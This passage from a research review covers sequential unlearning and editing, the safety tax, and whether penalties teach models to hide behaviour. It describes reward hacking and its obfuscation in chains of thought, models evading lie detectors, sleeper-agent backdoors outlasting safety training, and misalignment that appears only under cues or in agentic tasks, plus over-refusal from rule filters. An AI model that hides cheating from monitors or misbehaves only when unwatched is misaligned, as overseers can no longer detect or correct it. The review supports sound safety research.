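Belieni and colleagues got very different results with ALKN. Llama-3.2-3B kept 13% of its utility after two requests and 6% after five. They used other models and tuned the method themselves, which may explain the difference. Even so, a developer could not rely on a method whose success depends so heavily on the settings.

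### Damage beyond the forget set

TOFU probably makes interference look worse than it would be with more varied requests. Unlearning seems to suppress TOFU's stock phrases more than the names that follow them, so five requests in the same format suppress the same phrases five times.

Retained examples that share the forget set's sentence patterns can repair some of this damage. Ren and colleagues report that unlearning reduces utility less when the retain set resembles the forget set in form, and TOFU's two sets are unusually similar in this way. Developers don't know what people will later ask them to delete, so their retain sets may contain nothing similar.

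Training a model to forget something can also damage related knowledge. Ren and colleagues describe models that lost information about bomb-making after being trained to forget material on theft. In other experiments, a model failed to answer a harmless question because the prompt also contained a question about forgotten material. They infer that the model has learned to treat certain content as a signal to perform badly. Each time developers train the model to forget something else, they may add another such signal.

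Wuerkaixi and colleagues made Llama-2-7B forget three Harry Potter books, one after another, and the damage was severe. They tested the model on retained material and on TRAVIS, a collection of passages on many subjects that they had generated from the models' own likely training data. After NPO, the model scored zero on both tests, even though it was trained on a retain set throughout. ALKN preserved the most utility of the methods compared, but after three requests the model still kept only 66% of its original score on the retained material and 73% on TRAVIS.

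Tests that overlap with the retain set can hide such losses. Belieni and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-3B to forget real people, using questions about 180 other people both as the retain set and as part of the utility test. After the first forgetting request with SimNPO, the utility score rose from 0.497 to 0.724. The model had been trained on some of the test material, so the score is weak evidence of whether it kept knowledge that neither the retain set nor the test covered.

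Later training could also undo earlier deletions, for example if the retain set restores phrases that an earlier request suppressed. There is less evidence that this happens often. Belieni and colleagues measured forgetting over all the requests so far. With NPO, overlap with the true TOFU answers fell from 36% after the first request to 21% after the fifth. But this average could hide individual facts that returned, and they did not test whether retraining would bring the facts back.

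### Four requests on news articles

Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, tested four deletion requests in a row on MUSE's BBC news articles. They compared SimNPO with a modified version that also pushes the model's activations for forgotten text away from those for retained text. This separation is meant to reduce the damage from later deletions. Both scores in the table run from 0 to 1. A forgetting score of 1 means the model forgot at least as much as a model retrained without the articles.

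| | Request 1 | Request 2 | Request 3 | Request 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retained knowledge, SimNPO | 0.475 | 0.406 | 0.414 | 0.298 |
| Retained knowledge, modified | 0.423 | 0.405 | 0.441 | 0.410 |
| Forgetting, SimNPO | 0.556 | 0.807 | 0.801 | 1.000 |
| Forgetting, modified | 0.839 | 0.766 | 0.713 | 0.604 |

Between the first and fourth requests, SimNPO lost 37.1% of the retained knowledge, while the modified version lost 3.0%. This comparison overstates the modified version's advantage, because its forgetting weakened over the sequence of requests while SimNPO's grew stronger. On a score that combines forgetting with retained knowledge, the two ended close together, at 0.489 for the modified version and 0.460 for SimNPO.

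The percentages also leave out the knowledge lost at the first request. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need for Unlearning* (Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives a retained-knowledge score of 0.555 for the model that MUSE supplies for the news articles, before any unlearning. Relative to that score, SimNPO lost about 46% over the four requests. The modified version lost about 26%, nearly all of it at the first request. The modification thus seems to have increased the loss from the first deletion and greatly reduced the loss from later ones.

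The separation of activations may not explain this. When Tang and Khanna reduced the strength of the added term to 0.3 of its usual value, the model did about as well as SimNPO after the first request, then fell to 0.103 after the third and 0.061 after the fourth. That is far worse than with no protection, whereas one would expect weaker protection just to help less. They report only one chain for each setting, so chance may have played a part.

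### Deleting most of the data

Zare Zade and colleagues deleted 20 of TOFU's 200 authors from a model at each of nine steps, until only 20 were left. The retain set shrank at every step, leaving less data to preserve the model's knowledge of the remaining authors. They also ran ten-step chains that removed two or ten authors at a time. After each step, they averaged a utility score and a forgetting score, both out of 100.

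Gradient ascent's score fell to almost zero immediately, even with a retain set. NPO and refusal training began fairly well but declined as the larger deletions continued. The researchers' own method stayed close to 75 throughout the nine steps. They make a copy of the model whose attention, the mechanism for picking out relevant earlier words, is less selective. The copy still writes fluent sentences but recalls facts poorly. They then train the model to imitate the copy on the forget set. Once the model matches the copy, the loss is at its minimum and training stops changing the model, whereas gradient ascent has no such stopping point.

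A model can keep a steady average even when it is useless, though. Direct preference optimization averaged around 45 through the nine steps, but after a single request to forget 20 authors, the same method had a utility score of 0 and a forgetting score of 74. Its steady average is therefore weak evidence that it withstands repeated deletion, because a model that starts with almost no utility can't lose much more.

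### Thousands of edited facts

Repeated model editing raises the same problem on a larger scale, since a developer may want to update thousands of facts. In *Model Editing at Scale Leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), Akshat Gupta and colleagues applied long sequences of edits with two early methods, MEMIT and the older ROME, which changes a single layer. The models gradually lost earlier edits and other abilities, then collapsed abruptly. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024) found that even one ROME edit could ruin a model.

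In *Rebuilding ROME* (2024), Gupta and colleagues traced the single edits behind some of these collapses to an inconsistency in how the published code computed its updates. After correcting the code, they no longer saw the model collapse during long sequences of edits. Repeated editing had exposed a fault in the method that a short test would usually miss.

AlphaEdit, which restricts edits to directions that existing knowledge does not use, raised the limit further. It also penalises changes to facts edited earlier in the sequence. AlphaEdit reported that after 2,000 edits, applied 100 at a time, models kept both the new facts and their general abilities far better than with earlier methods. In 2025, UltraEdit reported applying as many as a million edits.

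Edits succeed less often in realistic tests. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) points out that many evaluations supply the correct preceding words as the model produces each part of its answer, so an early mistake cannot cause later ones. When models had to write their answers unaided, single edits succeeded 38.5% of the time, compared with about 96% in earlier reports. When edits were made in sequence, the methods it tested failed badly by 1,000 edits. A claim of a million successful edits therefore needs a test in which the model writes the whole answer itself. Even edits that pass such a test may not last, since ordinary fine-tuning often weakens those made with AlphaEdit.

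### Collecting requests into batches

The simplest way to avoid a long sequence of corrections is to combine requests. Ren and colleagues suggest running unlearning on all the deleted material each time, instead of adding another correction to an already corrected model. This need not take much computation. In one study they cite, training on a random 5% of a forget set worked about as well as training on all of it.

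However, to start again from the original model, the developer must keep that model and at least some of the text that people asked to have deleted. Privacy rules may not allow this. Legal deadlines for deletion also limit how long the developer can wait to form a larger batch.

Larger batches can do more damage. Zare Zade and colleagues tested direct preference optimization on single requests. The utility score stayed almost unchanged, at about 76, when the model had to forget two authors, but fell to zero when it had to forget ten. Batching removes interference between successive updates, but the developer still needs a method that can handle the whole batch.

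### Keeping updates out of each other's way

Belieni and colleagues' remedy, continual orthogonal projection (COP), lets deletion requests arrive separately but restricts how each one may change the weights. Like AlphaEdit, which protects facts the model should keep, COP requires that a change not affect a layer's output for certain inputs. In COP, these are the inputs that earlier forget sets produced at that layer, so the restriction protects completed deletions.

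COP stores the main directions of those inputs as the columns of a matrix V. It then replaces each proposed gradient G with

G(I − VVᵀ),

where I is the identity matrix. This removes the part of the update that would act on the stored directions. The restriction works both ways: a later request can neither bring the forgotten text back along those directions nor push it down further and waste utility.

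The following results are for Llama-3.2-3B on TOFU, where the original utility score was 0.667. Answer overlap is the share of the true wording that appears in the model's answers about all the forgotten authors, so a lower figure means more forgetting.

| Method | Utility after request 1 | Utility after request 5 | Answer overlap after request 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.641 | 0.224 | 7% |
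| Gradient difference with COP | 0.641 | 0.566 | 38% |
| NPO | 0.658 | 0.456 | 21% |
| NPO with COP | 0.614 | 0.571 | 33% |
| SimNPO | 0.613 | 0.554 | 36% |
| SimNPO with COP | 0.614 | 0.600 | 38% |
| Refusal training | 0.634 | 0.056 | 3% |
| Refusal training with COP | 0.635 | 0.477 | 4% |

SimNPO allows the fairest comparison, because its two versions began with the same utility and ended with similar forgetting. With COP, the first request reduced the original utility by 8%, and the next four together reduced the remaining utility by about 2%, compared with 10% without COP. COP's advantage with NPO is harder to interpret on this model, because the version with COP forgot less. The two NPO versions also differed after the first request, when there was no earlier deletion to protect, because they were tuned separately. On the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, NPO did better on both counts with COP,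 with a final utility of 0.532 instead of 0.496 and slightly more forgetting.

With each request, the projection leaves less room in the weights for later changes. Belieni and colleagues let each request reserve up to 256 directions in a layer. If every request used its full allowance, twelve requests would reserve every direction in a layer with 3,072 inputs, and no later request could change that layer. Similar requests share directions, so it may take more than twelve to fill the layer, but a new request that falls entirely within the reserved directions still cannot change it. Reserving fewer directions per request leaves more room but weakens the protection. The experiments covered only five requests, with one random seed and models of up to 3 billion weights.

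### Rules instead of new weights

A developer can avoid repeated damage to the weights by not changing them. *ICCU* (Pan and Wang, 2026) turns each deletion request into written rules that tell the model when to refuse. The system groups the examples in a forget set by meaning and uses a language model to write a one-sentence rule describing each group, such as one covering instructions for making hazardous chemical or biological agents. It then discards the examples and keeps each rule and a numerical summary of the group's position in an embedding space, where texts with similar meanings lie close together.

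The system measures each question's distance from the stored groups and lets distant questions through. For closer ones, a language model checks whether any of the nearest rules applies. A new deletion request only adds rules, so the order of requests does not matter, and the developer can reverse a deletion by removing its rules.

Pan and Wang used a separate filter with rules for the biology, cybersecurity and chemistry questions in WMDP. The system refused 97.3% of the biology questions with only the biology rules active and 96.8% with all three sets active. In a longer test with 20 TOFU requests, adding later requests barely changed the refusal rates for earlier ones. Qwen3-14B's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 74.7% to 73.1% with all three sets of rules in the filter. It fell to 25.1%, about the level of guessing, after NPO changed the model's weights to handle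 the same three WMDP topics.

The rules cause over-refusal and require extra computation. In the WMDP test, each set of rules alone made the system refuse 1.3% to 3.0% of MMLU questions, and all three together made it refuse 3.1%. The small increase suggests that the mistaken refusals overlapped, but rules on many unrelated subjects could block a larger share. Questions close to a forbidden topic also took longer, about 146 milliseconds for biology compared with 45 for MMLU, because a model had to process the rules.

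Pan and Wang acknowledge that the forgotten material stays in the weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the rules, so the approach offers little protection once the weights are public. It may suit a company that controls access to its model and wants to stop it from discussing certain subjects, but it doesn't meet a demand to erase the information.

### Is repetition itself the cause?

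The most direct evidence that repetition matters comes from Wuerkaixi and colleagues, who found that deletion requests did more damage in a sequence than alone, even when the amount of forgetting was the same. But they attribute this to the way the updates work, because training applies full force to material that earlier requests have already weakened. When COP blocked updates along the directions of earlier deletions, most of the extra damage disappeared for SimNPO.

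Comparing one large deletion with several small ones also suggests that the method matters more than the number of requests. Zare Zade and colleagues used NPO to remove ten TOFU authors in one request, and their model kept about 75% of its utility. Belieni and colleagues used NPO to remove ten authors over five requests, and one model kept 83% while another kept 68%. In both studies, refusal training with an ordinary retain loss reduced utility almost to zero, whether the authors were removed all at once or two at a time. The studies used different models and scoring, so the comparison is rough, but splitting the deletion into five requests was not clearly worse than doing it in one.

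The size of the updates matters too. In the earlier experiment with 100 deletion requests to Yi-6B, the model could recover from the damage at one learning rate but not at a rate six times higher.

Repeated suppression therefore does not have to ruin a model, and much of the harm comes from updates that are too strong or that interfere with one another. But even with the methods that held up best, models lost some utility, and most of the unlearning chains had ten requests or fewer. Over thousands of requests, a developer could still run out of directions in which to change the weights without disturbing earlier deletions or knowledge the model needs.

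## Does penalising an output teach a model to hide it?

In reinforcement learning, developers can discourage a behaviour by lowering the score of every answer that shows it. The score depends only on what the grader sees, so a model can avoid the penalty by dropping the behaviour or by showing it only where nobody grades it. Experiments have produced both results. Concealment is more likely when the behaviour still earns a reward, or when training leaves out some of the situations in which it occurs.

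### What the penalty rewards

Suppose a model is learning to write programs, and a grader runs each program on a few tests. Sometimes the model reward hacks, which means that it gets a high score without doing the task, for instance by writing code that works only on those tests. Let R be the score for passing the tests, let d be 1 if the grader notices a hack and 0 otherwise, and let λ be the size of the penalty. Training then favours weights that give a high average value of

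R − λd.

An honest program and a hack that the grader misses both have d = 0. If the hack passes more tests than an honest attempt, training makes the hack more likely. The model doesn't need to plan to deceive anyone for this to happen, because the algorithm strengthens whatever scored well. The average also covers only the training tasks, so it puts no direct pressure on what the model does elsewhere.

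In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) examined what determines whether a model becomes honest or learns to evade the detector. They built about 65,000 examples in which a model can either report facts from its prompt or contradict them. In one, a finance chief asks about problems with an app that has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the false reply is that nothing unusual has happened. They used a probe on the model's activations as a lie detector. Truthful replies scored 1, detected lies −1 and undetected lies 2. Undetected lies scored highest to imitate hurried reviewers who prefer a pleasing falsehood.

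If the detector catches a share t of all lies, a model that always lies earns on average

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t.

This is less than the reward for honesty once t exceeds one third, but a model whose lies all go undetected still earns 2. A better detector therefore makes the most rewarding behaviour harder for the model to find but doesn't reduce the reward for it.

Whether training teaches a model to evade a lie detector depends partly on how much the model explores. With GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model tries several answers to each prompt, some models ended up lying in more than 85% of their replies. GRPO produced honest models when the detector was accurate enough, or when a strong KL penalty kept the model close to its original version. Direct preference optimization, which learns from fixed pairs of answers, kept the rate of lying below 25% at realistic detection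 rates. The original model was a Llama chat model that had already been trained to be honest, so staying close to it favoured honesty. For a model that lied from the start, the same penalty would presumably help preserve the lying.

### Penalising stated plans

Many recent models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. In March 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported on training that penalised this reasoning when it revealed a plan to reward hack. As Cundy and Gleave describe the study, the reasoning no longer included the statements that had set off the monitor, but the cheating continued. This is known as obfuscated reward hacking.

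The model was penalised for stating its plan to cheat, but cheating still raised its score, so it could avoid the penalty by leaving out the statement. Baker and colleagues knew which answers really cheated, but used that knowledge only to evaluate the model. The correction resembles a wrapper, since it changed what the model wrote about its behaviour but not the behaviour itself. It also removed an easy way for the developers to notice the cheating.

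### Good conduct in chat

Penalties can also miss a behaviour because they cover the wrong tasks. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic described models that had learned to reward hack in a realistic version of the company's training. The models also misbehaved in ways unrelated to the hacks, an example of emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues had reported this effect earlier that year. After they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, it also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice.

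The Anthropic researchers then gave their models standard safety training, using reinforcement learning from human feedback on chat-like prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the misalignment disappeared from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some agentic tests, where a model carries out a task over several steps. The 70% is the worst result among these tests, so it doesn't show how much usually remains.

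The safety training may have corrected these models' conduct in chat without changing their conduct in agentic tasks, which would not mean it taught them to hide anything. A developer who tested only in chat would miss the remaining behaviour whether or not the models had learned to hide it, but the remedy would differ. Adding agentic tasks to the training might be enough if the original training simply didn't affect behaviour there. But if the models had learned to respond to signs that a grader was watching, further penalties could sharpen the distinction they draw between watched and unwatched situations.

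Dubiński and colleagues looked for the same pattern in smaller experiments with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. They asked the models eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck, once in ordinary form and once with an instruction to format the answer as Python code. The second form resembled the insecure code in the training data. The table shows how often the answers were misaligned.

| Training | Ordinary questions | Questions with the code format |
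|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code mixed with good chat | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code mixed with good chat | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% insecure code mixed with good chat | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% insecure code mixed with good chat | under 2.1% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code first, then 10,000 good chats | near zero | 0.41% |

Models trained on a mix of good and bad examples gave clean results on the ordinary questions but still misbehaved often in the code format. Even a slight cue could trigger misbehaviour. In another experiment, the bad examples were all fish recipes with poisonous ingredients. When these made up 20% of the training data, GPT-4o never gave a misaligned answer to a user who was bored on a road trip, but did so 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

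The last row is the closest to a correction, because the good examples came after the bad ones, and its result is much more encouraging than the others. With the code format, 0.41% of answers were misaligned, or about ten out of 2,400 (three models, eight questions and 100 answers to each), and these were concentrated in two of the questions. Dubiński and colleagues emphasise that this was ten times the rate without the code format, but training on ordinary good conversation had almost removed the behaviour in both settings.

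It is unclear why so much more misalignment survived in Anthropic's study. Its models learned to misbehave in a different way and faced different tests. Perhaps a long task with tools doesn't resemble a chat, whereas a question about making money still does, even when the answer has to look like code.

### Sleeper agents

The best-known evidence that a behaviour can survive safety training comes from an older paper, "Sleeper Agents", which Hubinger and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic, published in January 2024. They trained models to misbehave only when a certain trigger appeared in the prompt, a hidden condition called a backdoor. The behaviour could persist through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that provoke the bad behaviour and train the model not to show it on them.

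*Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, notes that adversarial training sometimes made the models better at recognising their triggers. If training penalises a model for misbehaving on a prompt that merely resembles its trigger, the model can improve its score by responding only to the exact trigger. It then passes more tests but still misbehaves whenever the real trigger appears.

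Hubinger and colleagues trained the backdoor into their models on purpose, so their study is weak evidence of how often one would form by accident. The fish-recipe and code-format experiments are better evidence, because nobody told those models to treat fish or Python as a signal, though the researchers did choose training data in which the cue and the bad behaviour appeared together.

Later work suggests why such conditions might be hard to remove. In 2026, Lasnier and colleagues studied backdoors that make a model switch languages. The trigger relied largely on the attention heads (components that pass information between words) that the model normally uses to represent its output language. If other backdoors work this way, a developer cannot remove them by cutting out a separate part of the network. Soligo and colleagues found that narrow and broad misalignment correspond to different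 directions in a model's activations, so a correction could suppress one and leave the other.

### When the behaviour goes away

Some penalised behaviours disappear. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) tested Dynalize, a method that looks for patterns a reward model overrates and adds a penalty for each one. When a pattern disappears, the method removes its penalty. During training on clinical counselling, the rarer patterns disappeared within a few steps. The most common ones persisted at low rates until the end, but without penalties, one pattern could spread to most of the model's replies.

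This is good evidence that penalties can reduce a behaviour quickly, but weaker evidence that they remove it everywhere. A judge model looked for the patterns in replies to new prompts from the same task, so it would have missed any that survived in other kinds of task. Penalties for other behaviours also failed to stop one pattern, which kept spreading until a penalty explicitly covered it.

The honest models in Cundy and Gleave's study are more impressive in one respect, because undetected lies earned more reward than the truth. But such experiments may not reflect ordinary training, because researchers who study concealment tend to create strong pressure towards it, by rewarding undetected lies, inserting a backdoor or training on thousands of bad examples. Ordinary training may well remove a bad habit that earns no reward. Dubiński and colleagues themselves call their setting a toy one.

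The objection is a good reason not to treat these percentages as forecasts for commercial models. It is weaker against the Anthropic study, which used a realistic training process, and it doesn't undermine the narrower claim that a model can pass a test and still misbehave elsewhere. But few studies penalise an unwanted behaviour and then look for it across many unrelated settings, so nobody can say how often training removes such a behaviour altogether.

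### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

In inoculation prompting, developers leave the bad examples in the training data but add an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour, then remove the instruction when people use the model. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, first demonstrated this with harmless habits. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics problems with answers in Spanish and in capital letters. Without an added instruction, the model picked up both habits. When every training example began with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English but still often used capitals.

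Tan and colleagues then tried the method on emergent misalignment. They added the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three sets of training data: insecure code, reward hacking, and odd tastes in art and music. In all three cases, the models gave far fewer misaligned answers once the instruction was removed. They still showed the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code, because the instruction described malice in general.

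The proposed explanation is that training changes the weights less when the model is already likely to give the training answer. The instruction describes the assistant as malicious, which makes malicious answers more likely, so training on them should change the model's general behaviour less.

Two experiments support this account. In one, an instruction that mentioned writing code without describing the flaw in it did not prevent the misalignment. In the other, Tan and colleagues first taught a small model that a character called Alice writes in capitals and another called Bob speaks Spanish. An instruction that relied on one of these associations worked as an inoculation only after this training.

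In a second paper titled *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Wichers and colleagues applied the idea to programs written to pass particular tests. They recommend trying several instructions on the original model and choosing whichever best brings out the unwanted behaviour. But in the experiments on emergent misalignment in *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), the instructions often failed to bring out the behaviour, possibly because the original model refused to comply.

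The most important result comes from MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, who told their models during reinforcement learning that reward hacking was allowed. Dubiński and colleagues report that this reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%, and that Anthropic has begun to use the technique in training Claude. The method does not require developers to catch every hack, which makes it attractive when graders are unreliable.

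However, inoculation can itself leave behaviour that appears only under a hidden condition. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on ordinary data plus 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used that format. They then trained ten models with the added instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of the ten almost never gave that name when the instruction was absent, but gave it nearly every time when the instruction was present.

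That last figure partly reflects obedience, since the instruction asks for an unexpected character. Obedience doesn't explain as easily why the name also came back under an instruction never to adopt one. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that a prompt tended to bring back more of the suppressed behaviour when it produced activations closer to those in the inoculated training context, and that this predicted the effect better than similarity of wording did. An instruction and its opposite may produce similar activations, which could partly explain why both brought the name back.

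The results also depended on the instruction. When Dubiński and colleagues inoculated against the same persona with different wording, all the models stopped using the name, and only prompts very similar to that wording restored it. A developer could hardly have predicted which instruction would let a wider range of prompts bring the name back.

Anthropic's results may be better partly because it used reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on answers it has written itself. Dubiński and colleagues imitated this by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on its own deliberately wrong trivia answers. Under the exact training instruction, 11.6% of its answers to the eight open questions were misaligned, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's wrong answers. With a harmless or opposite instruction, the misalignment disappeared. Training Qwen3-32B on its own wrong answers did not help.

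Dubiński and colleagues also credit written reasoning, which Anthropic's models used throughout, with reducing misalignment. Training DeepSeek-V3.1 on answers with reasoning lowered the rate of misalignment under the training instruction from 18.4% to 3.1%. But most of that drop did not depend on the reasoning, because training on answers from the same source with the reasoning removed cut the rate to 6.3%.

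Inoculation can suppress good habits too. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) cites work by Riché and Warncke, who found that a fixed training instruction can make both wanted and unwanted traits depend on the prompt. The paper proposes adding the instruction only to examples that contain the unwanted behaviour, and training on clean examples without the instruction. Developers would need to identify some clean examples, but would not have to discard the rest. Gradient routing, which confines what a model learns from chosen data to chosen weights, has a similar goal but changes the training algorithm instead of the prompts.

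### Leaving the reasoning ungraded

OpenAI now advises developers not to let automated graders see a model's reasoning, as part of the early guidelines for reinforcement learning in its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026. Graders should still penalise attempts to hack the training tasks, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Because this penalises the cheating itself, a model gains nothing directly by leaving its plans out of its reasoning. Developers should also fix the tasks so that hacks do not earn a reward, which would remove the incentive that sustained the cheating in the study by Baker and colleagues.

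These are recommendations, and OpenAI describes full safety cases (structured arguments that a training run is safe enough to continue) as an aspiration. Keeping the reasoning from the graders may also protect it only partly, because the same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so penalising the answer could change the reasoning too. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) states that the company measures, during training and before release, how reliably monitors can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. These measurements could reveal a decline in reliability, whatever its cause, provided the tests include misbehaviour that OpenAI can confirm without relying on the reasoning.

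## Does suppressing content after training make a model less useful?

People who complain that safety training "lobotomises" AI models have a serious argument. A model uses the same weights for every subject, so training it to refuse questions about explosives may also change how it handles chemistry, programming and fiction. Developers mainly check whether the dangerous answers have stopped, so they may not notice that other answers have got worse. Long sequences of unlearning requests can cause this kind of damage, but the complaint is about ordinary safety training, which may involve only one round.

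The complaint that suppression makes a model less useful combines three claims, which can be tested separately. If the model has lost an ability, it should do worse on tasks it has no reason to refuse, such as mathematics problems. If it has kept the ability but declines to use it, it should refuse harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones. If its answers have become narrower, its repeated answers to the same question should be more alike than before. A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. None of them measures what a model loses when content is left out of its training data.

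### The alignment tax

OpenAI ran into the first problem in 2022 with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Reinforcement learning from human feedback made the model better at following instructions but lowered its scores on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. This loss of utility became known as the alignment tax. OpenAI removed most of it by mixing pretraining text into the reinforcement learning, so that training maximised the average of

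R − β · log(π/π₀) + γ · log π(pretraining text).

R is the score from the reward model, and the second term penalises drift from π₀, the model before reinforcement learning. The last term falls whenever the model gets worse at predicting ordinary text, so it serves the same purpose as a retain set in unlearning. Raising β instead, to keep the model closer to π₀, worked less well.

The loss of ability also depended on model size. Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2022 that small models got worse under this kind of training, while models with 13 and 52 billion weights did as well as before or better on general language tests. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a later study that again found losses in translation, reading comprehension and question answering. The best remedy in that study was model merging, which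 combines the weights of different versions of a model, though a slight loss remained.

Results from very small models are weak evidence on this question. *Project Spillover* (2026), a preprint on GPT-2, reports that after safety training with LoRA the model refused every harmful request but could no longer do basic arithmetic or write code, and calls this a digital lobotomy. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and could do little arithmetic or programming before the safety training. The preprint describes that training as naive. A small model trained mostly on refusals may learn to refuse everything, so a failed sum would not show that it had forgotten how to add. Even if GPT-2 did lose these abilities, Bai and colleagues' results suggest that the loss would be a poor guide to the effects on large models.

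### The safety tax on reasoning models

Stronger evidence comes from reasoning models, which use a long chain of thought. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion weights, on 1,000 harmful requests paired with safe replies. They tried two sets of replies: SafeChain, where the model reasons at length before replying, and DirectRefusal, which they made, where every refusal follows the same short thought. They then tested the model on competition mathematics (AIME and MATH500) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

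| Version of the model | AIME | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| Then DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |

DirectRefusal made the model much safer, but lowered its scores by more than reasoning training had raised them. SafeChain lowered scores by 7 points on average, though part of that drop comes from a 10-point fall on AIME, which is only three of its 30 problems. Two other reasoning models showed a similar trade-off.

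It is less clear that the model had lost its ability to reason. It was trained five times on the 1,000 examples in DirectRefusal, which show brief thinking followed by a refusal. It may have learned to think briefly about everything, which would hurt its performance most on problems that need long solutions. The training also contained no mathematics or harmless questions to counteract this. Huang and colleagues call their procedure a simplified version of how companies make such models, and it is harsher than it needs to be. DeepSeek, for example, has described a final stage of training for its R1 model that trains safety and reasoning together.

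How much safety training harms reasoning depends heavily on the safety data. Xie, Huang and colleagues suspected that the damage came from training a model on text written by another model or a person (*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, 2026). They had a smaller model, s1.1-7B, rewrite the safety examples in its own words, then trained it on the rewritten examples with all other settings unchanged. Before any safety training, its average reasoning score was 57.8%.

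| Safety data | Reasoning, original wording | Reasoning, own wording | Safety, original wording | Safety, own wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

Rewording the DirectRefusal data cut the loss from 39 points to 9 but made the model slightly less safe. Familiar wording may not be the only reason for the improvement, because rewording also turned one fixed thought into many different ones. The two datasets that gained most were the two whose reasoning followed a set pattern, a single thought in DirectRefusal and three steps in R1-ACT. STAR-1, whose reasoning was more varied, gained little.

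The testing method also casts some doubt on the results. It allowed 5,000 tokens for reasoning and answer together, and s1.1-7B scored 28.7% on a broad knowledge test where an ordinary chat model of the same size scored 57.4%. The reasoning model is unlikely to have known only half as much, so the scores probably also reflect whether a model finished within the token limit and in the expected format. Xie and colleagues also found that ten safety examples were enough to produce effective refusals. If so, much of the performance loss in these experiments came from training that the refusals did not need.

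A third approach changes the algorithm. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, used reinforcement learning on safety and reasoning problems at the same time. Let g_s be the gradient that would improve safety and g_r the gradient that would improve reasoning. When the two conflict, meaning that their inner product ⟨g_s, g_r⟩ is negative, the method replaces the safety gradient with

g_s − (⟨g_s, g_r⟩ / ‖g_r‖²) · g_r.

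This method removes the part of the safety update that would make reasoning worse. It resembles the projections used in sequential unlearning to protect earlier deletions. Sun and colleagues claim that it effectively eliminates the safety tax, but their proof covers only the first-order effect of each update. Steps of ordinary size can still do some harm.

Their results are good, though not quite that good. A 7-billion-weight model averaged 65.5% on mathematics, programming and general knowledge before the training and 64.8% after it, but its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 39.8% to 33.7%. A 14-billion-weight model gained half a point on average, and DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion weights, lost 1.3 points on MMLU. Because the training also included mathematics and programming practice, gains from that practice may have masked losses from the safety part. Projection made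 a modest difference in the 7-billion-weight model, which scored 2.5 points lower on MATH500 and 1.2 points lower on LiveCodeBench without it.

### Why some training causes more forgetting

Any fine-tuning, including safety training, can make a model lose some of its knowledge. In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five Llama models on factual questions and then tested them on other factual questions. Models trained on 1,920 examples did up to 14% worse than models trained on 240.

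The 14% figure appears to mix the effects of how many facts the model was trained on and how unfamiliar they were. Ye and colleagues sorted the training facts by how often the original model already got them right. The 14% matches a comparison between 1,920 facts that Llama-3-8B never got right and 240 that it got right between a quarter and half of the time. Training on 1,920 examples instead of 240 lowered performance by about 9 points when the facts were all unknown, and by less than 1 point when they were all half-known. The unfamiliar content seems to have done more harm than the quantity alone.

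Much of this loss was reversible. Ye and colleagues restored weights to their pretrained values, starting with those that had changed most. For the model trained on 1,920 unknown facts, restoring 20% of the weights undid over 90% of the total change and raised accuracy from 45.0% to 54.8%. Restoring 60% destroyed the model's ability to answer. As with other restoration experiments, this does not prove that the fine-tuned model still had the knowledge. But accuracy on the training questions also rose, which suggests that many of the changes were unnecessary. None of the training examples were refusals, so the study shows that careless fine-tuning can reduce accuracy but does not measure the effect of safety training.

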